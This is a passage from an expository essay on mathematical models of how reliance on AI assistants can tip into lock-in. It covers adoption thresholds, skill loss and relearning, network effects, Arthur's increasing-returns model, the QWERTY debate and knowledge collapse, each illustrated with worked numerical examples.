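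This lowers both thresholds. Dependent users still influence non-users but cannot leave directly, so on average users leave at only two-sevenths of the autonomous rate, and adoption can sustain itself with two-sevenths of the transmission it needed before. The upper threshold falls from 0.50 to about 0.14 and the lower one from 0.40 to about 0.11. Adoption still jumps from near zero to 75%, because both parts of the exit rate shrink by the same factor. A model that ignores how hard it is for dependent users to leave would place the tipping point far too high.

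For competence, use the made-up scores from before, which are 100 on an unaided task for non-users and autonomous users and 60 for dependent users. After the jump, 25% of the population are non-users, 21% are autonomous and 54% are dependent. The average score is:

0.25 × 100 + 0.21 × 100 + 0.54 × 60 ≈ 79

A tiny rise in β past the threshold thus makes the population lose 21 points. With α = 0.05, a 4% rise in β at a similar level of adoption would make it lose about a quarter of a point.

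If dependent users scored 90 instead of 60, the average would fall by only 5 points. If they scored 60, gains among the few autonomous users would hardly make up for the loss. Autonomous users would have to score about 200 to keep the average at 100.

Competence also falls later than use rises. In a fixed group where everyone starts as an autonomous user, the dependent share takes about ten months to get halfway to 71%. Tests given soon after a jump in adoption would miss most of the loss.

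So far the calculation has let only non-users support independence. If autonomous users support it as well, as Solé's account suggests, the extra exit rate becomes α(1 − D)², where D is the dependent share of the whole population. Write φ (phi) for the dependent share of users. Repeating the calculation near zero adoption gives a new condition for two stable outcomes:

α(2φ − 1) > δ

If no more than half of users are dependent, the left side is zero or negative, and the population cannot tip however strong the reinforcement is. With φ at five-sevenths it can still tip, but α must be more than 2.3 times δ. For α = 0.40, the jump goes to 35% adoption instead of 75%, and average competence falls to 90 instead of 79. One of the most important unknowns in the model is therefore whether people who use assistants carefully still help to sustain careful reasoning.

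### When support fades at a different rate

The squared term came from the assumption that a user needs the influence of two independent people. If one is enough, the extra exit rate is α(1 − x), and the equation becomes:

growth of x = x[(β − α)(1 − x) − δ]

This is the simple contagion model with β − α in place of β. Adoption takes off at the same upper threshold, β = δ + α, but grows smoothly from zero to 1 − δ/(β − α). With δ = 0.10 and α = 0.40, it settles at 9% when β is 0.51 and 50% when β is 0.60, and it returns through the same levels when β falls. Reinforcement still delays the take-off, but it no longer causes a jump or lock-in. As adoption rises, recruitment and support now weaken in the same proportion, so growth per user is never faster than at the start.

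Replacing the square with a general power p, so that the extra exit is α(1 − x)^p, shows how much fading the result needs. The condition for two stable outcomes becomes:

α(p − 1) > δ

With p = 2 this is the familiar α > δ. With p = 1.5, α must be more than twice δ, and with p = 3, more than half of δ is enough. In the worked example, any p above 1.25 gives a jump. Among these versions, only p = 2 matches the condition that Primary reports, so there is good reason to use it in the reconstruction. That match is not evidence of how support for independent work fades in a real office. To measure that, a researcher would have to compare how quickly people give up an assistant in groups with different levels of use.

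Quite different models also produce a jump. In Wang's, the feedback runs through human relationships. Wang calls the resulting pattern a backward bifurcation, meaning that a second equilibrium appears before the low-use state becomes unstable. In the limit where casual users become dependent very quickly, and relationships erode and rebuild at equal rates, the condition is that the extra pull of AI when relationships are weakest exceeds the rate at which dependent users recover without help. This closely resembles α > δ, since in both models the feedback has to be stronger than spontaneous exit.

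Quan-Hoang Vuong's model of how a society moves from a normal to an artificial information environment has a similar structure. Its equation, like the reconstruction, contains a cubic term. Vuong proves that the model has three regimes, in which capture is certain, impossible or dependent on the starting point. Capture takes more capacity to start than to sustain, so the society recovers only after capacity falls below the level needed to start capture.

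The agreement among the three models shows that a jump with hysteresis doesn't depend on one particular equation. But it isn't independent evidence that AI use behaves this way, because all three assume a feedback that gets stronger as reliance spreads.

The equation also assumes everyone is alike, and averaging over people who differ can hide a tipping point. Krueger and colleagues note that outcomes in Granovetter's model can change discontinuously even if average preferences stay the same. Two schools with the same average α could therefore respond differently to the same rise in β.

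### When someone installs the assistant

In the equation, zero users means no recruitment, so the low state is perfectly stable below the upper threshold. An outside push changes this, for example when a software maker builds the assistant into an existing program. If the push converts a fraction s of the remaining non-users each month, the equation gains the term s(1 − x).

With δ = 0.10, α = 0.40 and β = 0.45, a push of 0.1% per month moves the low state from zero to about 2% and lowers the ridge from 18% to about 15%. At a little over 0.2% per month, the low state and the ridge meet and vanish, and adoption drifts up to the high state. In a company of 1,000 people where nobody uses the assistant yet, that push is about two extra users a month. A small push can therefore remove the low state well before β reaches the upper threshold of 0.50.

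The 2% push used in the earlier example of installation has a larger effect. The biggest push that still allows two stable outcomes, at any value of β, is:

s = α[1 − ∛(δ/α)]³

For these rates, that is 2.03% per month. Above it, the two hollows merge into one, and adoption climbs steeply with β but doesn't jump. If installation drives the spread of assistants, use could rise quickly along an S-shaped curve without any tipping point in β.

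A temporary push can still cause lock-in. Starting from zero at β = 0.45, a push of 2% a month takes adoption past the 18% tipping point within about a year. If the push then stops, peer influence keeps raising adoption until it settles near 70%, even though β has not changed.

### Small groups

The equation describes an average, which is accurate for a city but not for a team, where one person's decision to stop using the assistant changes adoption by several percentage points. In a small group, a few people quitting in a row can push adoption past the tipping point by chance.

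How long a group takes to lose its last user by chance depends strongly on its size. If people change their habits at random at the same rates as before, with β at 0.45, a team of 20 that starts at the high state, with 14 users, takes ten years on average. A group of 100 takes roughly three centuries, and a group of 1,000 takes longer than the age of the universe. Lock-in is therefore a useful idea for a large organization or a country, but hardly for a team, where staff turnover and changing products would intervene anyway.

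Holehouse and Pollitt's model of two competing technologies also has long waits of this kind. In it, they compared people who choose what is best for themselves with people who choose what is best for everyone. The altruists converged more strongly on one option but were also more likely to get stuck on the worse one. Altruism does not prevent lock-in in the model, because each person still judges the options by what others are doing now.

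Chance can also make a small group look bistable when it is not. Holehouse and Pollitt describe the economist Alan Kirman's model of ants that choose between two food sources. An ant sometimes switches on its own and sometimes follows an ant from the other source. Suppose it switches alone at a rate of 0.01 per minute and follows at a rate of 0.50 per minute when all the others are at the other source. A colony of 20 then spends more than half its time with over 80% of the ants at one source, though which source changes over time, while a colony of 1,000 splits about evenly. The equation for the average split has only one stable state. The same process could explain why nearly everyone uses an assistant in one office of 20 and hardly anyone does in the office next door.

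### Offices and friendships in place of even mixing

In the equation, everyone influences everyone else equally. Real influence runs through teams, classes and friendships, which changes the thresholds. In the network version of Wang's model, the thresholds depend on the spectral radius of the exposure matrix. This matrix lists how strongly each group influences every other group, and its spectral radius measures how much the whole pattern of links amplifies a small initial amount of reliance.

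For example, suppose two teams each have δ = 0.10, α = 0.40 and β = 0.45. Each team alone is below the upper threshold of 0.50, so use that starts with one person would die out. Now suppose each team also influences the other at a quarter of its internal strength, while support for independence still comes only from within the team. The spectral radius is 1.25, so the effective transmission rate is 0.45 × 1.25 = 0.56. This is above the threshold, so use spreads in both teams from a few initial users. Wang's analysis shows more generally that links between groups can destabilize a population even when every group would be safe on its own.

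Hubs, people with very many contacts, can have a stronger effect. The simple contagion model loses its threshold in many large networks, and reinforcement does not necessarily restore it. If the spectral radius keeps growing with the network, the upper threshold, (δ + α) divided by that radius, shrinks toward zero. Strong support raises the threshold at any given size but cannot stop it from shrinking as the network grows.

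Suppose many teams form a long line and neighbouring teams regularly exchange staff, so that use changes gradually along the line. If one stretch has high use and the rest has none, the high-use stretch in the worked example expands when β is above about 0.42 and shrinks when β is below it. For a single isolated team, high use and no use are both stable when β is between 0.40 and 0.50, but in the line one of them eventually takes over unless β is almost exactly 0.42.

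This makes lock-in easier to reverse but also easier to enter. A high-use population that still contains a sizeable low-use stretch can return to low use once β falls below 0.42, even if β is still above the lower threshold. But in a low-use population, one high-use stretch is enough to start the spread at any β above 0.42, even below the upper threshold. If teams exchange staff only rarely, the boundary between high-use and low-use teams can stop moving, and the two can remain neighbours indefinitely under the same conditions.

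## Adding skill loss to the model

In the models so far, lock-in depends on other people, because users recruit more users and independent colleagues become too rare to draw anyone back. But a person can also become locked in without anyone else's influence. Someone who hands work to an assistant practises less, so their unaided work gets worse and the assistant looks like the better choice for the next task.

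Modelling skill loss requires a second quantity, skill (h), which measures the quality of a person's unaided work from 0 to 1. People can take up or drop an assistant in a day, but skill takes weeks or months to build or fade. A person's present skill therefore reflects their past use of the assistant. Five papers from 2026 put this idea into equations, some for one person and some for whole populations.

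### One learner and one assistant

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, modelled a learner who faces a long run of similar tasks and gets feedback on each. Two quantities change: the learner's skill, h, and the share of tasks the learner hands to the assistant, d. The assistant's quality, q, stays fixed. With the paper's default settings the equations are:

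growth of h = h(1 − h)[(1 − d)(1 − h) − 2dh]

growth of d = 3d(1 − d)[(1 − h)² − (1 − q)²]

In the first equation, the learner practises on the share of tasks they keep, 1 − d, and gains more when there is more left to learn. Skill fades on the share they hand over, and the 2 makes fading twice as strong as learning. The factor h(1 − h) slows all change near the ends of the scale. In the second equation, the squares measure how bad the learner's and the assistant's errors are. The learner delegates more whenever the assistant's errors are smaller, and colleagues don't influence the decision.

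Suppose q is 0.5. If the learner's skill is exactly 0.5 and they delegate exactly one third of their tasks, nothing changes, because the learner and the assistant do equally well and practice on two thirds of the tasks makes up for fading on the rest. This balance point is the ridge in the tray. The next table shows what happens to two learners who start by delegating a third of their tasks, one with a skill of 0.55 and the other with 0.45. The figures come from solving the two equations step by step, in arbitrary units of time.

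| Time | Stronger learner: skill | Share delegated | Weaker learner: skill | Share delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 33% | 0.45 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 28% | 0.46 | 39% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 19% | 0.39 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.77 | 3% | 0.14 | 99% |
| 20 | 0.92 | under 1% | 0.04 | over 99% |

The skill gap between the two learners grows from 0.10 to 0.88, although they have the same assistant and started with the same habits. At time 2 the weaker learner has improved slightly and the stronger one has slipped, so a teacher who tested them then would probably worry about the wrong person. If the weaker learner had never used the assistant, their skill would have reached 0.89 by time 10.

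The learners diverge because how much each one delegates depends on their results. If both always delegated a third of their tasks, both would end up with a skill of 0.5. Huang and Vishnoi proved that with a fixed share, skill always settles at a single level. When the share adapts to results, skill can settle at either of two levels, with a single boundary between them. The boundary rises with skill, so a beginner cannot safely delegate as much as an expert.

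A better assistant makes the safe region smaller. If q rises to 0.8, the balance point moves to a skill of 0.8 with only 11% of tasks delegated, and the stronger learner in the table would also end up dependent. Learning from the assistant's answers helps, but it doesn't remove the trap. If studying those answers pulled the learner's skill toward the assistant's half as strongly as fading lowers it, a fully dependent learner would settle at a skill of 0.17 instead of zero.

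### The same trap when access changes

In *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, Krakauer (2026) tested for lock-in in a single person by varying a tool's availability from 0 to 1. As in the learner's case, skill and reliance change together. The person relies on the tool more when it is available and when their skill has dropped below a threshold.

In the model, a well-trained person keeps their skill until the tool's availability passes about 0.87, when their skill collapses to about 0.07. It recovers only when availability falls below about 0.38. At an availability of 0.6, the same person can settle at a skill of 0.99 or 0.19, depending on what they did before. If someone never learned the task without the tool, their skill collapses once availability passes about 0.38. The model therefore supports teaching arithmetic before handing out calculators.

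Krakauer also limits the skill a user can build through practice to the fraction of the tool's workings that the user can reconstruct mentally. This limit is high for a map and low for satellite navigation, and when it is low enough, even experts lose their skill. This is a strong assumption, because a driver who practises without the device can learn from street signs and paper maps, so the device's hidden workings need not limit what the driver can relearn.

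### Relearning from almost nothing

The most pessimistic of these papers on recovery is by Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*. Their equations for skill and delegation are:

growth of h = 0.05(h + 0.01)(1 − h)(1 − d) − fdh

growth of d = gd(1 − d)(q − h) + peer pressure

Here f is the speed of forgetting and g is how strongly people respond to the gap between the assistant's ability, q, and their own. The factor (h + 0.01) reflects the idea that learning builds on what a person already knows. Ignoring the slowdown near full skill, someone with half their skill left relearns about 50 times as fast as someone with none. The 0.01 represents how much teaching can help someone who starts with no skill.

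The paper's main simulations include peer pressure, but the trap exists without it. With that term set to zero, full skill with no delegation and zero skill with full delegation are both stable as long as the assistant is worse than the best human (q below 1). The dependent state is stable because a person who delegates everything gets no practice, so their skill stays at zero. Delegation rises whenever q is greater than h, so they never take any work back.

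A person who loses access to the assistant resumes practice and starts to relearn the skill. The paper's supplement says that a person starting from zero needs about 2,000 units of time to regain half their skill, and its discussion says that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries. The equation supports neither figure. The 2,000 comes from dividing 1 by the initial speed of relearning, 0.0005 per unit, which ignores that relearning speeds up as skill returns. Solving the equation gives about 92 units from zero and 78 from a skill of 0.01, and the 78 matches the paper's own sensitivity analysis.

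To convert the model's time units into years, suppose a skill fades from 1 to 0.01 over a decade of full delegation. If f is 0.05, a decade equals 92 units, and regaining half the skill takes about eight and a half years. Across the range of f that Park and colleagues tested, 0.02 to 0.10, it takes between three and 17 years. Recovery this slow would matter to any employer or school.

The paper compares skill loss to gene loss in *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids and has lost about 87% of its ancestral genes because its host does their work. The comparison is imperfect because a person without a skill can learn it from a teacher or a book, if any remain, whereas the bacterium has no source from which to regain a lost gene.

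The "enrichment paradox" of the title is that a better assistant can leave people less capable. In simulations of 100 people with random variation, average skill stayed above 0.80 while q was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at a q of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. The equations alone would keep full skill stable until q reached 1. In the simulations, chance pushes people over the ridge at lower values of q, and peer pressure makes the loss of skill worse. The paper's benchmark comparison with human experts already put GPT-4.1 at 0.96 in 2025, though the researchers treat such scores as upper bounds on real competence.

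### When people copy whoever does better

People also watch how well others do. Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, modelled a population in which people sometimes compare their results with someone else's and tend to switch to the more successful way of working. The variables are the adoption share, x, and average skill, h. The value of AI-assisted work, b, is on the same scale as skill, so a b of 0.6 means that the assistant is worth as much as a person with a skill of 0.6. In the paper's main example:

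growth of h = 0.05(1 − x − h)

growth of x = x(1 − x)(b − 0.25x − h) + 0.002(1 − 2x)

Skill drifts toward 1 − x, the share of people still practising. Adoption grows when AI-assisted work is worth more than unaided work. The 0.25x term penalizes similarity, because AI-assisted work becomes less distinctive as more people use the same tools. The last term allows for people who switch for no particular reason.

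If b rises slowly, adoption gradually increases to about 5%, then jumps to over 99% when b reaches 0.925, and average skill collapses. If b then falls, adoption stays high until b reaches 0.325. Suppose a company sells its assistant below cost for a few years, raising b from 0.6 to 1.0, and then puts the price back up so that b returns to 0.6. Under 1% of people used the assistant before the offer, and about 99% use it afterwards, even though b is the same.

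In this model, AI use spreads by imitation, but skill loss causes the lock-in. Frigerio and colleagues found that two stable states are possible only if the share of skill that AI users eventually lose is greater than the similarity penalty plus eight times the rate of random switching. Without skill loss, this condition could not be met, however readily people copied each other.

The equations wrongly give everyone the average skill, so a person who has never used an assistant gets worse at the job when their colleagues start using one. When the researchers corrected this by tracking each person's skill separately, the people working without AI kept their skill, and unaided work stayed attractive for longer. With skills that adapt about as fast as people change their habits, the range of b with two stable states shrank from 0.33–0.92 to 0.79–0.96. The range disappeared when skills adapted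 about 2.8 times as fast as habits changed.

Krakauer fitted a curve to older studies of disuse and estimated that cognitive skills have a half-life of about 48 days. If that estimate is right, skills and habits change equally fast when people stick with a way of working for roughly 69 days, and with the example's settings, the lock-in disappears when they stick with it for roughly 190 days.

Stable habits, however, divide the population into people with nearly full skill and people with almost none, and the average doesn't show this split. An average of 0.60 could mean that everyone is slightly rusty or that four in ten people can no longer do the job.

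If AI companies made their products' output more varied, the similarity penalty would shrink and AI-assisted work would be worth more to people who already use AI. This would make heavy use harder to reverse. When the model tracks skills person by person, cutting the penalty from 0.25 to 0.10 barely changes the b at which adoption takes off (0.96 to 0.95), but lowers the b at which it falls back from 0.79 to 0.65.

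### Why people who go back don't persuade others

Two people can behave identically today but have very different skills, because one started using an assistant last week and the other five years ago. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, calls this individual memory and studied how it affects a population's chances of going back. In the simplest version, with no similarity penalty or random switching, the equation for adoption is:

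growth of x = 0.8x(1 − x)(b − n)

The variable n is the average skill of non-users. Users' skill doesn't appear in the equation because their work shows what the assistant can do, and nobody sees what they could do alone. One unit of time is the average gap between one person's decisions, which might be a week.

If everyone is an expert, n is 1, and AI spreads only if b is above 1. If everyone uses AI and has lost their skill, a person who goes back to working without AI starts with a skill of zero, so their work is poor and few people want to copy them. Anyone who does copy them also starts from zero. Like AI use in the earlier models, independent work spreads only if each person who returns to it persuades more than one other person before giving up.

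Lambiotte proved that this happens exactly when a returner's skill, averaged over the time they hold out, exceeds b. Suppose practice closes nearly a fifth of the remaining skill gap each week and b is 0.6. The paper's formula then gives a returner an average skill of about 0.26 over a stay of about a week and a half. Each returner persuades about 0.57 others, so the return dies out. It can succeed only if b falls below 0.32, although AI could spread among experts only once b rose above 1. Without skill loss, both thresholds would be 1.

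The lower threshold depends on how fast people relearn skills. Doubling that speed raises the threshold from 0.32 to 0.49, which makes going back easier. The speed at which skills fade doesn't affect the threshold, because they have already faded by the time everyone depends on AI. In simulations of 10,000 people, changing the speed of fading fourfold made no difference.

The faster skills fade, the lower the level of adoption at which a population tips into reliance. When b is 0.6, the tipping point is 71% adoption if skills fade slowly, 59% if they fade as fast as people learn, and 48% if they fade twice as fast as people learn. These figures apply to populations whose skills have had time to adjust to their habits.

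### Two towns with the same averages

When skills haven't had time to adjust, you can't tell from the adoption share which way a population will go. Suppose two towns each have 1,000 workers, 700 of whom use AI. In both towns, b is 0.6, and 600 workers are experts and 400 have no skill, so average skill is also the same.

| | Expert non-users | Expert AI users | Where the town ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
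| Town A | 300 of 300 | 300 of 700 | Nobody uses AI |
| Town B | 150 of 300 | 450 of 700 | Everybody uses AI |

The outcomes follow from a boundary that Lambiotte fitted to thousands of simulated populations. In town A, everybody who works without AI does excellent work, worth more than the assistant's 0.6, so users start copying them. In town B, half the non-users do poor work. Their average skill is 0.5, so the assistant looks better and its use spreads. Most of town B's experts are using AI, and nobody can see that their skill is fading.

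Expert users still affect the outcome, because those who switch back bring their remaining skill with them. In these simulations, a unit of skill held by a non-user had about three times the influence of one held by a user. The spread of skill also matters, because the least skilled non-users switch to AI first. A calculation that used only each group's average skill put the boundary in the wrong place and predicted lock-in too often. Adding the spread among non-users fixed most of the error, and the calculation then correctly predicted 93–98% of the runs.

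### How long a temporary advantage has to last

Lambiotte also worked out how long a period of low prices must last to lock a population in. Adoption starts low, with b at 0.6, and a few people randomly try the other way of working. Then b rises to 1.2 for a while and drops back to 0.6.

When the rise lasted 15 time units, the population returned to low adoption in all 20 simulated runs. At 16 units, 30% of the runs stayed at high adoption, and at 17 units or more, all of them did. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, the critical period is about four months. That is about three times as long as skills take to adapt.

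The faster skills fade, the shorter the period needs to be. It was 37 time units when skills faded at a quarter of the speed of relearning, and 11 when they faded four times as fast as relearning. Assistants that keep their users thinking would therefore lengthen this period in the model, but they would not make it easier to return once everyone had lost the skill.

### What reversibility depends on

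In all five models, skill fades when people hand over work to AI, but the models make different assumptions about how it returns. The next table shows how long a person who stops using AI completely needs to get back to half of full skill. For this comparison, every model uses the same basic learning speed, 0.05 per unit of time.

| Model | Speed of relearning | From a skill of 0.20 | From 0.01 | From zero |
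|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frigerio and colleagues; Lambiotte | Proportional to the skill still missing | 9 | 14 | 14 |
| Krakauer, with a fully transparent tool | Proportional to the skill still missing | 9 | 14 | 14 |
| Park and colleagues | Also proportional to the skill left, plus a little | 27 | 78 | 92 |
| Huang and Vishnoi | Also proportional to the skill left | 43 | 112 | never |

The basic speed doesn't mean exactly the same thing in each model, so comparisons within a row are more informative than comparisons down a column. In the first two rows, recovering from the loss of almost all skill takes only a little longer than recovering from the loss of most of it. In the last two, it takes nearly three times as long, and a person with no skill recovers slowly or not at all. Huang and Vishnoi chose their formula for mathematical convenience, to keep skill between 0 and 1, and say that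 it isn't an empirical claim about how people learn.

Lock-in does not require relearning to be this slow. The populations modelled by Frigerio and colleagues and Lambiotte get locked in although everyone in them could regain half their skill fairly quickly, because people go back to AI before they have regained it. Whether they get locked in depends on how fast people relearn compared with how long they persist without AI. Claims that the loss is practically permanent need the stronger assumption that relearning almost stops when little skill is left. Experiments that remove the assistant and then keep testing people could show which assumption is closer to the truth.

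The conclusion also depends on how much skill users lose. In the main example of Frigerio and colleagues, the condition for two stable states fails if regular AI users keep more than about 73% of their skill. That threshold falls to about 47% when skills adapt as fast as habits change. Lock-in is also less likely where skilled people get more out of the assistant. In a version of the model with similarity and random switching, Lambiotte added 0.4 times the user's own skill to the value of AI-assisted work, and the range of b with two stable states shrank from 0.24 to 0.05.

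Finally, people in these models judge by present results and don't plan ahead. The returner gives up after a week and a half because their work is still worse than the assistant's, even though it is improving every day. Real people sometimes put up with a bad month because they expect to get better, as people learning an instrument do. If many people did so here, the threshold for returning would be higher than 0.32 and reliance would be easier to reverse.

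## Adding the effects of other people's use

A person can get stuck with a technology without losing any skill, because other people's choices change what each option is worth. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) gives the example of an island where cars have just arrived and people may drive on either side of the road. Nobody minds which side they use, but if more drivers happen to use the left, the left becomes safer and everyone moves there. After that, no driver would change sides alone, even if the right were better for the island as a whole.

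### How one technology wins for good

In Arthur's model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time, choose whichever technology has the higher payoff for them at that moment, and keep it for good. Half of them, the R-types, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, prefer B. Each technology's payoff also rises as more people adopt it, for instance because its makers learn to fix its faults. The table replaces the letters in Arthur's payoffs with illustrative numbers, and nA and nB are the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B.

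| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | 20 + 2nA | 11 + 2nB |
| S-type | 11 + 2nA | 20 + 2nB |

An S-type prefers B by 9 points, but A gains 2 points for each person it leads by. If A leads by four, an S-type still picks B. If A leads by five, it gains 10 points and the S-type picks A. From then on both types choose A, so its lead keeps growing and nobody chooses B again. B can win in the same way.

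Until that happens, the lead moves one step toward A whenever an R-type arrives and one step toward B whenever an S-type does. If the order is random, each step is like a coin toss. The lead is certain to reach five on one side eventually, after 25 arrivals on average. The winner depends on who happens to arrive early. If the first two people both prefer A, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 70%. A would also win more often, two times in three, if R-types liked it better by 18 points instead of 9, because they would keep choosing it until B led by ten.

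Lock-in requires benefits that rise with use. Arthur also considered technologies whose benefits fall as they spread, such as hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out. People then tend to choose whichever technology has fewer users, and the market ends up evenly split.

The technology that wins may not be the better one. Suppose everyone has the same preferences, A gives each new user 10 points plus 1 for each earlier user of A, and B gives 8 points plus 2 for each earlier user of B. The first person picks A, and so does everyone after them. The eleventh person gets 20 points but would have got 28 if the first ten had all picked B. To switch the market at that stage, a government would have to spend about 42 points on subsidies for the next six people, after which B could compete without subsidies. If it waited until 100 people had chosen A, it would have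 to spend about 2,650 points. If it spent less, new users would go back to choosing A when the subsidies ended.

Simulations in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories* (Dolfsma and Leydesdorff, 2009) show the same all-or-nothing response. Large changes in the pull of popularity usually left the winning technology in place, and changes big enough to dislodge it usually moved the market to the other technology. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), the published version of the model, adds that lock-in can get worse when people try to foresee what others will choose.

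In Arthur's model, nobody gives up a technology, so it cannot describe people who stop using an AI assistant. But a worker choosing between an assistant and unaided work may face a payoff table similar to the model's if training, templates and deadlines all suit the way most colleagues work.

### Was QWERTY the wrong keyboard?

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes the best-known example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes, who developed the typewriter that Remington sold from the 1870s, rearranged its keys to stop the typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, American offices had no more than about 5,000 machines with the resulting QWERTY layout, and rivals soon offered machines without typebars, which could use more sensible layouts. When touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, its teachers used Remington's keyboard.

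Typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, and offices wanted the machines that most typists knew. Rival makers switched to QWERTY because they could change a machine's keys cheaply, while typists could not easily change their habits. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, because a typist could take the new skill to another firm. David argued that this process had locked in QWERTY by the mid-1890s and led the industry to standardize on "the wrong system".

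The claim that QWERTY was the wrong layout rested largely on US Navy experiments from the 1940s. They seemed to show that typists who switched to a rival layout, patented by August Dvorak, recovered the cost of retraining within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis reported "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. They told the story of the Navy study in *Typing Errors* (*Reason*, 1996).

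The Navy had retrained 14 typists on the Dvorak layout, and after 83 hours their speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, a 75% gain. Another 18 typists had extra training on QWERTY and gained 28%. But the study compared the first and last tests for the Dvorak group, and the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group, which raised the QWERTY group's starting speed and lowered its final one. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the higher starting speed alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. They also cited a later researcher's report that Dvorak, who owned the patent, had run the experiment himself. In 1956 the US government ran its own test and decided to keep QWERTY, according to the Library of Congress (2023).

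The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis reviewed put Dvorak's advantage at between 2% and 6%. Suppose it is 5% and a typist types for three hours a day. Dvorak would save nearly nine minutes a day, so it would take more than two years to make up for 83 hours of retraining. An experienced typist could sensibly stay with QWERTY even if people would type a little faster had the world started with Dvorak. Galbraith and Kay (2025) point out in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity* that textbooks still often use QWERTY as the classic case of an accident locking in an inferior standard.

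The QWERTY keyboard is good evidence that a standard can persist because everyone else uses it, but weak evidence that this does much harm. To show that a lock-in is inefficient, researchers must also test the alternative fairly and compare the gain from switching with the cost. Likewise, to show that a profession would be better off using less AI, they would have to measure how well people worked after relearning to work unaided, then subtract the cost of relearning. This research should not be left only to people with a stake in the answer, whether they sell assistants or campaign against them.

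### When good advice wears down shared knowledge

Other people's use of AI can also change how much shared knowledge there is. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models good decisions as needing both general and specific knowledge, each of which makes the other more useful. An investor, for example, needs general knowledge of how bonds and shares work, and specific knowledge of their own plans and tolerance for risk. In the model, studying teaches a person both at once, and the general knowledge spreads to others, who don't have to study to get it. AI advice tailored to the individual replaces the specific knowledge, which was the person's own reward for studying. People then study less, and the shared stock of general knowledge stops growing.

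A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how this can tip. Shared knowledge runs from 0 to 1. For someone who relies on AI advice, a decision is worth the level of shared knowledge times the accuracy of the advice. Someone who studies understands their own situation fully, so their decision is worth the level of shared knowledge, minus 0.2 for the effort of studying. Shared knowledge stays at 1 while people study and shrinks by 10% a year when nobody does.

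| Accuracy of AI advice | Studying pays if shared knowledge is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.40 |
| 75% | 0.80 |
| 85% | 1.33, which is impossible |

At 75% accuracy, a community that starts with full knowledge keeps studying. But if some disruption pushes shared knowledge below 0.80, everyone stops studying and the knowledge is gradually lost.

At 85%, everyone stops studying at once. In the first year each person's decisions are worth 0.85, up from 0.80 when they studied. A year later, shared knowledge has fallen to 0.90 and decisions are worth 0.77, less than before anyone used AI. Nobody goes back to studying, because anyone who did so alone would get only 0.70. After ten years decisions are worth 0.30.

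Acemoglu and colleagues proved a similar pattern in the full model. When people adjust their effort strongly to its benefits, a high-knowledge state and a state with no general knowledge can both be stable. As advice becomes more accurate, knowledge can collapse from more starting points, and beyond some level of accuracy collapse is the only outcome. People are therefore best off with advice that is only moderately accurate, and the researchers suggest deliberately making it less precise. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help.

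The researchers cite falling activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and on parts of Wikipedia as evidence that shared knowledge may already be suffering. Less activity doesn't prove that people know less, since a programmer may get the same answer from an assistant, but it does leave fewer public answers for the next person. The result also depends on people remaining a main source of new knowledge. The researchers found that if AI can generate useful data by itself, some general knowledge survives the collapse, so the trap matters less as AI systems discover more on their own.

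### When AI replaces the people who help others quit

In Wang's model, human support wears away. The model divides people into casual users, dependent users and those who rely mainly on each other, and uses an index from 0 to 1 to measure how much trusted and satisfying support people can get from others. The table uses illustrative rates to show how much a fall in this index speeds up recruitment and slows quitting.

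| | Full human support | No human support |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment rate per user, per month | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Dependent users who quit each month | 25% | 5% |

Suppose also that each month 20% of casual users stop and 10% become dependent. In this example, dependent use weakens relationships three times as fast as human contact rebuilds them, and casual use weakens them half as fast as dependent use does.

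With full human support, each new user brings in 0.93 others on average before quitting, so AI use dies out. If support falls by only about 6%, that number reaches one, which is enough for AI use to sustain itself. With no support, it would be four.

Solving Wang's equations with these rates gives two stable outcomes. In one, nobody relies on AI for support. In the other, 43% of people rely mainly on each other, the rest are split equally between casual and dependent use, and human support is at a quarter of its full level. A dependent user in the second outcome takes ten months on average to quit, compared with four months in a population with full support. The tipping point between the two outcomes is at only about 6% use.

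In this example, a population that has avoided the trap could still fall into it after one bad year. Wang proved that recovery is certain from any starting point if each user would recruit fewer than one other person even with no human support. Here that number is four, and it would have to fall below one for Wang's guarantee to apply.

The strength of the feedback is uncertain. Wang cites a four-week randomized study of chatbot use in which heavier voluntary use was associated with more loneliness and emotional dependence. Participants chose how much extra to use the chatbot, so lonelier people may have used it more. Wang also cites a survey in which companion chatbots increased some users' social confidence and raised the risk of isolation for others. If AI use helps people make friends, the feedback reverses and there is no trap.

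### When nobody else checks

Someone who checks everything an assistant writes works more slowly than a colleague who doesn't. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* treats this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being selfish whatever the other does, although both do better when neither is selfish than when both are. With illustrative payoffs, two colleagues who both check get 3 each, and two who both skip checking get 2 each. If only one checks, the checker gets 1 and the other gets 4.

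A pure prisoner's dilemma has no tipping point, because skipping the checks always gives each person a better result, so everyone ends up skipping them wherever they start. History matters only if a way of working becomes more rewarding as more people adopt it. The paper adds this effect by changing Arthur's payoff formula. A way of working is worth its quality divided by the effort it takes, plus a bonus that grows with the number of people who work the same way. The quality of unchecked work eventually falls as more people delegate, because errors spread and fewer people can spot them.

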